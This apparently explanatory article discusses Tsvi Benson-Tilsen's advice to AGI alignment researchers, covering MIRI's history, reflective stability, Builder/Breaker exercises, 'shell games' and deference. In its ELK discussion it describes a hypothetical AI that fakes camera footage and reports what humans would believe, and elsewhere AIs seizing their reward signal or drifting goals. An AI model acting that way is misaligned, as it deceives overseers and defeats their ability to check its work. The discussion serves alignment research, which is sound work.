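# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's advice to researchers on the core problems of AGI alignment

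## The post, its author and its debt to MIRI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, published *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* on 22 November 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Alignment is the task of designing an AI so that it does what people would want it to do. Benson-Tilsen writes for people who hope to solve alignment, and his advice concerns method, including what to doubt, how to produce and discard ideas, how much to read, and what the work may demand of them. The post contains no technical results. He gave himself one day to write it and warns that it is not a consensus view and comes "without evidence or justification".

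The intended audience is small. Benson-Tilsen writes only about minds and how to design them. He leaves out governance, recruiting, fundraising and field-building (drawing people and money into a research area), though he does not call these unimportant. He also turns away readers who mainly want a job in AI safety, because he thinks very few of the people who say they want to help with technical safety are working on the parts of the problem that matter.

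He cites as credentials about a decade of trying to solve the problem and some mentoring of others, with what he calls unknown success. He spent much of that decade at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that did some of the earliest work on alignment. He joined in June 2017, according to a Foresight Institute profile, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. By then he had a mathematics degree from Chicago, was on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley, and had collaborated on "Logical Induction", a paper on how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. At MIRI he worked on the foundations of rational agency, including decision rules that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself.

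He stayed seven years. According to the notes to an interview on the podcast Doom Debates, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic methods of raising human intelligence. In his profile on the funding site Manifund, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he describes his work as formerly AGI alignment and now human intelligence enhancement. According to *Singularity crisis ahead?*, a press article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he switched because he had concluded that he was not smart enough to solve alignment, and that probably nobody now alive is. He had already made this change when he wrote the advice.

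### What the advice takes for granted

Benson-Tilsen assumes that aligning an AGI is very difficult, "probably more difficult than anything humanity has ever done". He also assumes that the field is pre-paradigm, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success, and that nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution. If this premise is right, alignment students can't learn from a textbook which questions are open and what would count as an answer, as chemistry students can. Much of the later advice about reading and doubting follows from this premise.

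He makes no assumptions about how AGI will resemble or differ from current AI, so a reader can't assume that a finding about today's chatbots will carry over to AGI, or that it won't.

The "core problems" of the title are the questions that somebody must answer to align an AGI. Benson-Tilsen refuses to list them because, he says, the field has never stated its problems well. When pressed in the comments, he offers one example, "what are values", and says that the existing discussion of it has been thin and mostly aimed at the wrong question. He rates most current research low by that standard, including the mathematical kind that MIRI long pursued.

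### Why he would prefer that people did something else

Benson-Tilsen tells his intended readers that he does not especially think they should try to solve the core problems of AGI alignment. He writes that stopping research into making AI more capable matters more. He also considers human intelligence amplification a better investment, meaning the use of genetic or other methods to raise human intelligence so that more capable people can work on alignment. He explains part of his reasoning in a reply under the post, where he says that research that makes the risks clear to outsiders may currently be worth more than alignment research itself because it helps slow capabilities research. He thinks slowing that research is more likely to succeed and to help soon. On Doom Debates, he argued that society should stigmatize AGI development as it does gain-of-function research, in which laboratories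 make viruses more dangerous to study them.

The two preferences are connected. Children born with the help of genetic selection need some twenty years or more to become researchers, so amplification by that route can only matter if AGI does not arrive first, and a halt is the obvious way to ensure that. It is less clear whether states would agree to one. Benson-Tilsen once made a quick list of things that governments had banned preemptively, including blinding laser weapons and nuclear missiles in low Earth orbit. Readers objected that missiles in orbit offer little that submarines do not already provide, so generals gave up nothing by the treaties, whereas almost everyone expects AGI to be enormously useful. He defended the laser example because, as he understood it, the lasers were ready for deployment when the ban came. But he had not claimed that a ban on AGI would be easy, and he conceded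 that a serious study might find no precedent remotely like it. The list therefore does little to show that a halt is achievable.

Yudkowsky holds a similar view of amplification, which has drawn sharper objections. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher associated with MIRI, asked him how the augmented people would solve alignment, and whether they would do anything other than what researchers do now, which is theorize and experiment on weaker systems. Yudkowsky answered that they could solve it however they liked once they were "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He said he had guesses about the method, but that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further.

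Several readers found this unsatisfying. One pointed out that many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics but still did useful work once others had given them its foundations, so withholding hints could stunt the field. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had already published over a million words on how to think about such problems. Another critic called the approach a worse version of handing alignment over to future AI systems, a plan he attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic, because developers can control an AI in ways that nobody would accept for human beings.

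Yudkowsky's answer has some substance. He thinks the main benefit of higher intelligence is better judgement, meaning that people are no longer fooled by their own bad ideas, and he leaves the method open. The comparison with AI overlooks that a more intelligent person starts out with more or less human motives, while an AI that is to do alignment research must already be trustworthy enough for people to rely on its results. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has made the related point that human enhancement is far less risky than building AGI and that it is much easier to tell when it has succeeded, as MIRI (2024) reported in its *Mission and Strategy Update*. None of this shows that the augmented people would find a solution, and Kosoy's question about what they would actually do remains unanswered.

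### Which properties of a mind last

Reflective stability is the clearest example of what Benson-Tilsen means by a core problem. A property of a mind is reflectively stable if it persists when the mind examines and changes itself. He thinks the field has mistaken the subject for a search for mathematical guarantees or a theory of ideal rationality, and has missed a simpler point.

The argument is that a highly capable mind must have some source from which it keeps gaining knowledge. Gaining knowledge on that scale changes the mind deeply, and such deep change means that many strong goal-pursuing processes are acting on every part of it. Nothing in the mind then lasts unless something makes it last, whether it is a data format, a way of dividing the world into concepts, or a safety constraint. So anyone who wants the property "this machine does not kill all humans" to persist has to know what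 sort of thing can persist in such a mind, which is specialized knowledge because most things can't. The elements that determine the mind's goals must actively maintain themselves.

An apparent counterexample is the Bayesian reasoner. This is a program that holds a set of hypotheses, gives each a starting probability, and revises the probabilities as data arrive. The revision follows Bayes' theorem, by which the new probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is

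P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*).

After the program has run for a year, every probability in its memory may have changed, but the rule that updates them is the same as on the first day. That rule looks like a part of the architecture that learning cannot change.

Benson-Tilsen denies that it solves anything. He thinks giving the reasoner goals would not help, because the same trouble would return with a textbook agent that scores outcomes, predicts what each action would bring about and picks the action with the best expected score. In both cases the designer has fixed the components in advance, and all the change takes place inside them. By "deep" he means change that does not fit those components and alters elements one would have taken for the foundation. If a program with a variable labelled "hypotheses" became capable enough, it would end up considering hypotheses that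 are not stored in that variable. He writes that "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". He compares this to human culture, which grew out of a biological species but is not just another species.

Readers raised several doubts. One found the argument too unclear to analyse, especially the steps from knowledge to deep change and from deep change to strong goal-pursuits acting on everything. Another could not believe that an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from scratch. A third argued that some of a mind's structure should be predictable, because all minds have limited energy and memory and wiring uses resources, so large systems tend to develop specialized modules. A more practical response was that mainstream alignment research tacitly expects humans to stay in charge of how an AGI revises its goals. The commenter thought this workable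 but wanted its proponents to say so openly, because an AI that learns continuously might come to apply a word like "human" mostly to artificial minds, and its goals would shift along with the word.

Benson-Tilsen conceded that he has no idea what happens in the limit, and he guesses that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects becomes stable in some important sense. He thinks constraints on minds probably exist too, some as firm as the mathematics of information, but that nobody knows how to use them to control what a mind pursues. He insists only that the parts people now regard as core architecture would be overturned, probably soon.

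That claim is weaker than the original steps suggest, and more defensible. If goals do settle in the end, the argument no longer implies that good values will be lost, only that nobody can tell in advance which description of a mind's values will still be true of it later. The step from deep change to pervasive goal-pursuit remains an assertion. It also assumes something about how AGI will work, which conflicts slightly with the guide's promise to presume nothing on that subject.

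Benson-Tilsen points readers to his earlier essay, "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty", as a compressed account of the main challenges, though he adds that it probably won't be very useful to them. The essay describes the same difficulty from the viewpoint of someone watching the mind grow. He borrows the image of Neurath's ship, which the sailors must rebuild plank by plank while staying afloat. What the observer has learned about one part of the mind goes out of date when other parts change, much as code behaves differently once someone alters a function it calls. New ideas also tend to be alien. An outsider listening to set theorists can tell that they are reasoning, but cannot check the reasoning or see what follows from it. The novelty cannot simply be kept out, because it is the reason for wanting such a mind.

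The essay allows for partial knowledge. A spectator who could not foresee any of Garry Kasparov's moves could still predict that he would win. Similarly, an observer who knew what an AGI fundamentally wanted might predict its overall effect without following its thoughts. But Benson-Tilsen holds that existing concepts of values and agency do not explain what sets the direction of a mind's effects, so he counts "what are values" as a core problem.

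### The MIRI inheritance

Most of these premises have recognizable precedents. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky described alignment as a set of "pre-paradigmatic" puzzles with no authority to say which parts are key, and complained that a scientific education leaves people unprepared for such work. He also argued that once an AI's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training, they generalize further than its alignment does. His example is human evolution, which optimized people only for leaving descendants. When their intelligence grew rapidly, they went to the Moon and invented contraception.

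Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen explain the difficulty differently, however. Yudkowsky denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that ordinary human science would succeed given a century and unlimited retries. He considers the problem lethal because there is a deadline and because a mistake on the "first critical try", when an AI is first powerful enough to kill everyone, would leave nobody to learn from it. He would therefore count any survivors at all as a success. Benson-Tilsen does not mention the single try. One of his main reasons is that minds themselves are large and strange, which a longer deadline would not change.

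Soares argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that a busy field can miss the one thing that matters. His "hard bit" is the sharp left turn, the moment when an AI's abilities begin to spread rapidly into new domains and its alignment fails to keep up. He asks whether each proposal addresses this problem, avoids it or assumes it away. Training an AI to be truthful, for instance, does not explain how the truthfulness would survive the turn. He adds that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed even at making diamonds, and that truth is a harder concept than diamond. In his view, Eric Drexler's plan to rely on many narrow AI services avoids the problem. He thinks John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would arrive at does address it, but doubts that it will work.

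Soares wrote both sides of these exchanges, using "imaginary" versions of his colleagues, and said that he was probably misrepresenting them in places. The post is good evidence of how someone at MIRI sorted research plans in 2022, but it gives little support for the sorting itself. Several of the people he answers doubt that the sharp left turn will happen as he describes, and he does not try to prove that it will.

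MIRI meanwhile was losing faith in its own research. In its account of its history, MIRI says that Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and that it turned to alignment around 2003 after Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. In 2017, the year Benson-Tilsen joined, it moved to a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed". In 2023 the institute put policy and communications ahead of research, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It said that it no longer expected anyone to find a technical solution in time, and that the public had been more receptive to warnings than it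 had expected. MIRI added in the same document that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should pursue cognitive enhancement first. Benson-Tilsen ranks the two in almost the same way.

Lisa Thiergart, who contributed to the update, dissented in it, arguing that research was what MIRI could do better than others over the medium and long term and that it should keep a substantial focus there. A commenter went further and thought a solution was possible within ten years. The commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they could not give up the idea of absolute rest, and progress looked impossible until someone arrived with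 different concepts. The commenter accepted that the field lacks the right ideas, but concluded that more people should try from independent starting points. Benson-Tilsen wrote his guide to help such people, even though he would rather put the effort elsewhere.

MIRI has since moved further in the same direction. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising appeal that it had two teams, for communications and governance, and still supported "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, and even the $2.3 million listed as research was largely for governance. In June 2026, MIRI introduced a daily channel of AI news and commentary for a general audience in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) and repeated its call for a global halt. Soares spends much of his time on public warnings. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added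 to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. The most recent posts on MIRI's own site in early December 2026 were of the same kind, including a memo on whether anyone could simply switch off a rogue AI and another on China's willingness to negotiate.

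## Inventing, breaking and generalizing from alignment proposals

Benson-Tilsen's premises imply that anyone who attempts the technical problem anyway has no tested methods to follow. Much of his post therefore describes how to work purely with ideas, starting with what he calls true doubt. A researcher comes up with an appealing idea for aligning an AGI, then doubts it until they find the fundamental reason it cannot work. Benson-Tilsen thinks people who can't do this will contribute nothing significant to the hard parts of the problem.

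Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to doubt whatever made an idea attractive, because if they find only a small flaw, they will patch it and carry on. They should also doubt their views on matters that hardly look like questions, such as what goodness and truth are, or whether concepts ultimately rest on observation or on mathematics. They should question their motives too, since they may secretly hope that an idea is good because it would bring collaborators, recognition or funding. But he does not want people to crush "butterfly ideas", which are still too new and fragile to survive criticism.

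In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives an example of this wish. In the 1990s a man he calls Mr. L told a mailing list that he had designed a spaceship drive that worked without expelling anything. Weights circled inside a drum and moved faster along one side than the other, which supposedly pushed the drum toward the faster side. But whatever speeds the weights up and slows them down receives an equal push in the opposite direction. Mr. L replied that he knew this and had added "compensators", whose design was secret, and that his spreadsheet showed a net force. Yudkowsky admits he can't read minds, but guesses that Mr. L had begun to expect fame before he noticed the flaw, and then added complications until he could no longer see why the machine failed.

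Yudkowsky connects the story to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option among many to look better than it is. Suppose an inventor tries 100 designs that all produce zero thrust, and each calculation contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best-looking design will seem to produce a thrust of about 2.5σ, compared with about 1.5σ if there were only ten designs. Complicated designs are harder to calculate, which makes σ larger. Even an honest inventor can therefore be fooled. Mr. L could have built his drive and seen that it didn't move, but nobody can safely test an alignment scheme on a superintelligence.

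### Babble, prune and the two players

Benson-Tilsen treats true doubt as part of a larger routine called babble and prune, which alternates between producing many ideas freely and discarding those that fail. The terms come from a series of LessWrong posts in January 2018. Their author compared thinking to the way infants learn to speak, making a wide range of sounds and gradually dropping those their language does not use. (The psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed a similar account of creative thought in 1960.) The author also warned that overly strict pruning leaves people with nothing to say, especially those who read far more than they write. Benson-Tilsen emphasizes the alternation, because each round of pruning should supply better concepts for the next round of babble. For example, a person who understood why the drive failed would stop rearranging the weights.

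His main example of the routine is Builder/Breaker, in which one player proposes an alignment scheme and the other looks for the reason it must fail. One person can play both parts. The names come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. The report describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses actions whose predicted footage people like. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake could produce perfect footage. The AI must have registered the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict that footage, so the problem is how to train it to report what it knows.

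The Builder first proposes to train a component, the "reporter", on easy cases where people know the right answers, hoping it will also answer honestly in hard ones. The Breaker then describes two possible reporters. One translates the AI's knowledge into human terms, while the other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answers in every easy case, so the training could produce either, and the second will report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person. The Builder may argue that the Breaker's scenario is implausible or contradictory. If that fails, the Builder needs a new proposal.

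In the next round, the Builder has human operators tamper with the vault and label the footage themselves, since they know what they did. The Breaker answers with a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough human. It catches every trick the operators could invent, but misses one that depends on physics no human knows. The Builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. The Breaker replies that ordinary training may learn such physics far more efficiently than any process people can follow, in which case the lessons will always lag behind what the AI knows. By then, the difficulty has moved from inattentive observers to a mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones, which is a much better statement of the problem. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. A later reviewer of ARC's work wrote that the problem was, as far as they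 knew, still open.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find a possible case where it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to replace it. They also find that they can work faster by imagining simple cases than by running experiments. Another reviewer of ARC's report found the rule strange and preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduces the risk.

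A version by the agent foundations researcher Abram Demski accommodates this. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) allows the Builder to argue for a merely probable conclusion, provided that the Builder states the assumption that excludes each counterexample. If a plan works unless *n* fair coins all land tails, it fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For ten coins that is about one in a thousand, which may be far too high if everyone's life depends on it, but for a billion coins the risk is negligible. Demski also regards the players as partners, with the Builder guarding against dismissing good plans and the Breaker against accepting bad ones. He warns that outsiders mistake the Breaker's objections for forecasts. A Breaker who says that an AI trained by reward might seize control of its own reward signal means only that reward alone does not rule this out.

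Benson-Tilsen recommends that beginners break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those along with more from the literature. He wants people to do five or ten times as much of this as they otherwise would, and ranks the advice among the most important in his post. He has no data to support these numbers. The available evidence that the exercise helps is testimony, such as a review by a newcomer who entered a contest on ARC's problem. The reviewer got most of the value of ARC's report from watching its two players at work, and recalled that people shared their strategies over lunch and dinner. The reviewer also conceded that so much attention to one problem may have reduced independent thinking.

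Benson-Tilsen also tells beginners to work mainly on complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI and leave components until later. Demski's reason is that the field has a list of sub-problems but no plan for combining their solutions to achieve safety, so a researcher may solve one and find that the solution doesn't fit into any plan. Benson-Tilsen's own reason is that people who study only components never learn about shell games.

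### Shell games

*Shell games* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) takes its name from the fairground swindle in which the ball is never under the shell the player picks. Benson-Tilsen applies the name to alignment proposals whose unsolved difficulty always seems to be in a part that nobody is currently examining.

His model is Bhāskara's wheel, a medieval design for a perpetual-motion machine. Its weighted bars reach further from the axle on the side going down than on the side coming up, so they exert more turning force on the way down and are supposed to keep the wheel turning forever. A questioner asks what extends the bars, and the inventor answers that the wheel's momentum flips them over. But flipping them uses up the wheel's energy. The inventor then suggests sliding the weights outward while they are level, which takes almost no energy, and fixing them in place. But the weights must come back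 in somewhere, and pushing them toward the axle near the bottom of the wheel means lifting them. The inventor adds a ramp to lift them, and the ramp pushes back on the wheel. Each of the inventor's answers is plausible if one looks only at the part under discussion.

A physicist can dismiss the whole family of designs without following this exchange. The work that gravity does on a weight of mass *m* depends only on the heights at which it starts and finishes:

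*W* = *mg*(*h*_start − *h*_end).

After a full turn each weight is back where it began, so *W* is zero whatever route the weight took, and friction then stops the wheel. Yudkowsky quotes a case from Carl Feynman, whose father, the physicist Richard Feynman, used to examine such plans for potential investors. In one set, the two found a heat exchanger that would have had to turn warm freon and cool air into hot freon and cold air. It was in the half of the machine that the inventors had not yet built. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in plans to build more capable AIs and then have them solve alignment.

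### A worked example: an AGI made of weak parts

Benson-Tilsen mentions schemes in which every part is too weak to do much harm while the whole is supposed to transform the world. For example, a developer might use ten thousand small AI models to try to cure a disease that no one has been able to cure. Some models would propose experiments, some would summarize results, and others would criticize and rank the proposals. Each model would see only a fragment of the project and forget it after an hour, and a human committee would approve the final plan. The developer would argue that the system is safe because no single model could deceive anyone or seize power.

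Benson-Tilsen's essay lists five questions to ask about such a scheme. The first is what work the system does that people could not, and which parts do that work and when. The developer can't attribute it to the models that propose experiments, because each knows too little, or to the ranking models, because they only choose among ideas that others supply. The discovery must therefore come from the messages the models exchange over several weeks. The argument from weak parts was about single models, so it doesn't cover that process.

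The second question is how the system becomes able to do the work. A cure requires understanding that nobody had before, and the system must gain it either in training or in use. If the system gains it in use, the developer has to explain why whatever steers the system's effects stays the same while it learns a great deal. If the system gains it in training, the developer has to explain how the training process found it without access to the new situations in which the system will later work. The partly trained system may have done its own research, but then a powerful and untested researcher existed before the developer had made anything safe. Or a transparent, inert search program might have found the answer. Benson-Tilsen says that it is an open question whether such a program is possible, and that building one would be a large advance in itself. A developer who says "training" when asked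 about safety in use, and "use" when asked about safety in training, is avoiding the problem.

The third question is how the system organizes its thinking and actions to have large effects. Something must decide which messages the models follow up and which experiments wait. It is hard to see how a simple queue could coordinate a difficult research programme, and if the queue is clever, the developer has found a part of the system that isn't weak. The fourth question is what determines the direction of those effects. The developer might cite the instruction to cure the disease, but many plans would satisfy it, including some with terrible side effects. The ranking models choose among these plans by standards that they picked up in training and that nobody has described.

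The last question is where and how heavily the scheme relies on human judgement. The committee must assess a plan its members could not have devised, which puts them in the same position as the people watching the vault. The developer could give them critic models as advisers, but safety would then depend heavily on those critics, although the original argument depended on no model being strong enough to matter.

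A missing answer is a reason to keep asking, but the scheme may still be sound. Benson-Tilsen notes that a brain consists of neurons that can do little separately, and that a building can stand even though different beams bear the load depending on where people put the furniture. The developer could make progress by showing, for instance, that every important idea has to pass through a message log that people can read. This would replace a vague worry with a specific question about the log.

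Yudkowsky recently put a question of this kind to Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It concerned a real proposal called debate, in which AIs argue against each other and humans judge. A crowd of fallible judges can be reliable. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading argument lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. Yudkowsky asked what property the judges need that coin flips lack, other than freedom from such a shared bias. Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him. A commenter objected that the difficulty is not specific to debate, because human alignment researchers will also disagree and somebody will have to judge between them. That is true,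 but it doesn't give advocates of debate an answer to Yudkowsky's question.

A more serious limit of the analogy with perpetual motion is that nobody has a law for alignment comparable to the conservation of energy. A later reviewer of *Shell games* called the comparison cute but said that it proves little by itself, since any particular proposal may not have the flaw. Benson-Tilsen conceded in the essay's comments that he had not made clear what the supposed conservation law was. One commenter on *Cat-Belling Problems* argued that critics must name a rule that every ordinary step obeys before they may demand to know which step breaks it. Yudkowsky himself warns that critics can demand too simple an answer. He imagines a prosecutor in the 1925 Scopes trial, over the teaching of evolution, who insists on hearing which monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. Evolution happened through many small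 changes, without any such birth, and a safe AI might conceivably lack a single decisive step too.

### From one failure to a general claim

When a proposal fails, Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to draw a much broader conclusion than the failure strictly supports, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to argue against it. This reverses Builder/Breaker, because researchers now try to break the general claim by finding a single workable proposal that doesn't do X. He admits that broader claims are more likely to be false, but he wants researchers to have hypotheses at all, and to ask which conclusion they would otherwise have reached only after years of accumulating cases.

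The fable behind the title of *Cat-Belling Problems* illustrates the reverse game. Some mice want to hang a warning bell on a cat that kills any mouse within half a second. After a few failed plans, they might conclude that no plan can work unless a mouse survives next to the cat. A commenter showed that this general claim was false by suggesting a trap that fastens the bell with no mouse present, but the claim had still given the mice a precise obstacle to work around.

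In one of Benson-Tilsen's two examples, a researcher who studies neural circuits to understand human minds decides that this route is too indirect. They should then consider whether every indirect way of studying minds takes a lot of work and reveals little of what matters, and whether the same is true of interpretability, the attempt to read what an artificial neural network represents from its internal workings. In the other example, someone who has thought hard about a chess-playing AI finds it too simple to be relevant, and considers whether they can learn what they need to know about minds from anything that is not like a mind.

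Both claims have weak points that a researcher playing the reverse game should find. A network's owner can read, copy and rerun every part of it, which nobody can do with a brain, so having only indirect access may be much less of a handicap. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that people might understand a finished model far faster than they could have discovered its contents by ordinary science. The chess claim depends on what counts as "like a mind". If a researcher decides this only after seeing whether a system was instructive, no example could contradict the claim.

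Benson-Tilsen tells researchers to alternate between examining details and stepping back to draw broad conclusions. When they step back, they should ask what elements a solution needs, how anyone could obtain them, and where they are most confused. He considers these large questions harder and treats all answers to them as provisional, but he wants researchers to ask them early and often, because a wrong assumption at that level keeps researchers from noticing a whole area of investigation for as long as they hold it.

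### Sound and hasty refutations

Without an experiment to test an idea, a researcher can also reject a good one for a bad reason. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, made this complaint in a comment on Demski's post. He described an AI that first learns from ordinary data and then receives reward for approaching diamonds. A Breaker objects that the AI may come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. In Turner's experience, people then give up on simple reward training and complicate their plans to avoid a speculative danger. He thinks they could instead ask which training conditions would produce that danger and investigate some of that today.

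Demski answered that the Builder is free to reply this way, and that running a test is a legitimate move. Turner accepted that his criticism applied to the game as he remembered people playing it. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments on current systems, because one can't easily learn about future systems by studying current ones. So the rules allow players to wait for an experiment, but players who expect to learn little from one have less reason to wait.

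The optimizer's curse also affects the Breaker. A critic who runs through a hundred stories of failure and keeps the most persuasive will usually have a persuasive one, whether or not the proposal is sound. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues count a vague counterexample only if someone could make it precise on demand. Christiano once rejected a scheme by imagining an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. When he filled in the details, the story proved impossible, because the computer would have had to simulate itself. He then found that a less detailed model raised the same difficulty, which gave him a better version of the objection. He agrees that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion.

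Competent people can disagree about even a precise objection. Turner pointed out that one of the arguments against his diamond example would defeat any training signal, including a hypothetical perfect one. A reader thought this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard, but Turner strongly disagreed with the argument.

Arguing against one's own generalizations helps with some of this, because it forces a researcher to state the claim, which others can then attack. But a person who argues both sides brings the same blind spots to each, much like the judges who share a bias, and Soares's exchanges with imaginary colleagues had that weakness. If the field lacks the right concepts, as Benson-Tilsen assumes, the exception to a general claim may depend on a concept that the researcher doesn't have, so failing to think of an exception is weak evidence that none exists. A second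 player who believes in the proposal would be a better test, though Benson-Tilsen does not ask for one. Demski treats the game as a search in which rejected branches remain available, so that a researcher who gets stuck elsewhere can return to them. That only works if the researcher has recorded which assumption made each proposal fail.

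## Learning from the field without deferring to it, and paying for the work

The blind spots that a researcher brings to both sides of Builder/Breaker often come from deference, which means adopting someone else's belief or priority without working through the reasons for it. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to presume that they already defer on many important questions. He considers this normal and necessary, but thinks it will probably keep them from contributing much to the core problems until they notice where they defer and start investigating for themselves. He worries most about background questions, because the answers determine what a person studies. Someone who assumes that AGI will resemble today's chatbots will choose different problems, skills and colleagues from someone who doesn't, and after several years may have put too much work into that path to reconsider.

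Benson-Tilsen's own career is an example of deference. In *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he recalls that around 2016 he would justify his work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, by saying it would show what sorts of agent are possible. This would help to explain reflective stability and eventually how to set an AI's values. He still thinks this explanation is true and useful, but he wishes he had said first that he worked on the subject mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. Many others followed Yudkowsky too, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that as a result the whole group put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI.

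### What deference does, and how to do it openly

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen explains that borrowed opinions work badly because they come without the details that produced them. Someone who has only heard that a research direction is promising can't tell which step to take next or which result should change their mind. People who are going to defer anyway also have less reason to look for new information.

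Groups can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose a researcher finds evidence that is four times as likely if some claim is true as if it is false, and two colleagues repeat the conclusion. A listener who began at even odds should believe the claim at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the listener mistakes the three for independent witnesses, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98%. People who then decide whom to trust by looking at whom others trust will make the error worse.

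People who defer to a leader often infer the leader's beliefs from behaviour, which may be partly public relations. They can then sincerely believe something the leader only pretended to believe. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks people to distinguish between accepting someone's testimony and copying a belief they have guessed from that person's actions, and to give substantial weight to what they can see for themselves.

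Most of the remedies in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) are ways of saying more precisely where an opinion came from. A newcomer who says that alignment is hard may notice that they can't recall the arguments, or that they would feel nervous saying the opposite. They could instead say that every expert whose writing makes sense to them thinks alignment is hard, but that they haven't tried it themselves. This tells the listener which judgement is the newcomer's own. If someone wants to argue, the newcomer can refer that person to one of the experts. The newcomer can also say what would make them stop trusting that expert, such as a record of plausible arguments that later turned out wrong.

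Sometimes a person can avoid relying on someone else's belief. A student who can't judge whether AGI is five or fifteen years away doesn't need an opinion on the date if they would choose the same project either way. Benson-Tilsen also takes a precaution from Descartes, who adopted a provisional moral code while he doubted everything else. A researcher can likewise keep behaving decently while questioning what goodness is.

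These tools do more to reveal deference than to reduce it. That helps critics, who can answer Yudkowsky's actual position when people stop presenting it as what everyone thinks. But the newcomer still holds a belief taken from someone else, and Benson-Tilsen lists how to "un-defer" among the problems he hasn't solved. A commenter on the 2022 essay suggested, as a partial answer, deferring to others about what deserves investigation but not about what is true. When a trusted colleague is confident of something surprising, the researcher plans to look into it and keeps their own view for now. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this seemed a better place to defer.

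As a mentor, Benson-Tilsen watched newcomers at workshops ask established experts, including him, what was important and what they should work on. He tried to show them that they were uncritically adopting a consensus, but never worked out how. One of his former mentees replied that a person can understand this and defer anyway, because friends and grantmakers reward deference. By this account, anyone who openly refuses to defer has to be ready to defend their whole position from scratch, which their peers don't have to do, and looks like a waste of time if they can't. The reply to this comment was that the situation is indeed bad, and that many of the tools fail if only one person uses them.

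Benson-Tilsen also warns against responding to the field with "Alignment to what?" and considering that independent thought. He agrees that the question is important and has no satisfactory answer, but he complains that people often ask it because it targets the easiest assumption to challenge, and so avoid hearing what someone else has learned. His own example of a core problem, "what are values", is very close to it, so the seriousness of the question must depend on whether the person goes on to work at an answer, rather than on its wording.

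### Reading Yudkowsky and little else

Benson-Tilsen recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, such as the list of lethalities and his articles on the website Arbital, and, optionally, the older *Creating Friendly AI*. He suggests not reading much more than that. He says that because no list of the core problems exists, a person could read everything written on alignment and still lack the understanding they need. He can't mean the limit strictly, because he also tells beginners to break proposals from the literature, which requires reading them.

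In a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a funding proposal for a seminar, Johannes Mayer gives some support to the advice. He has tried to teach alignment research, and found it hard to get students to seriously try to solve the difficult problems. Many turned to reading or learning mathematics instead, because that path was clear, even if demanding. He thought they were using the reading to escape, though he did not think it was bad in itself.

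Other evidence conflicts with this. MATS, a programme that trains aspiring researchers under mentors, interviewed 31 people in AI safety for *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (Jones, Kidd and colleagues, 2024). The interviewees repeatedly said that conceptual researchers have extensive knowledge of the literature and regularly debate with a network of colleagues. But they were describing researchers the field already recognizes, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that the field recognizes the right work.

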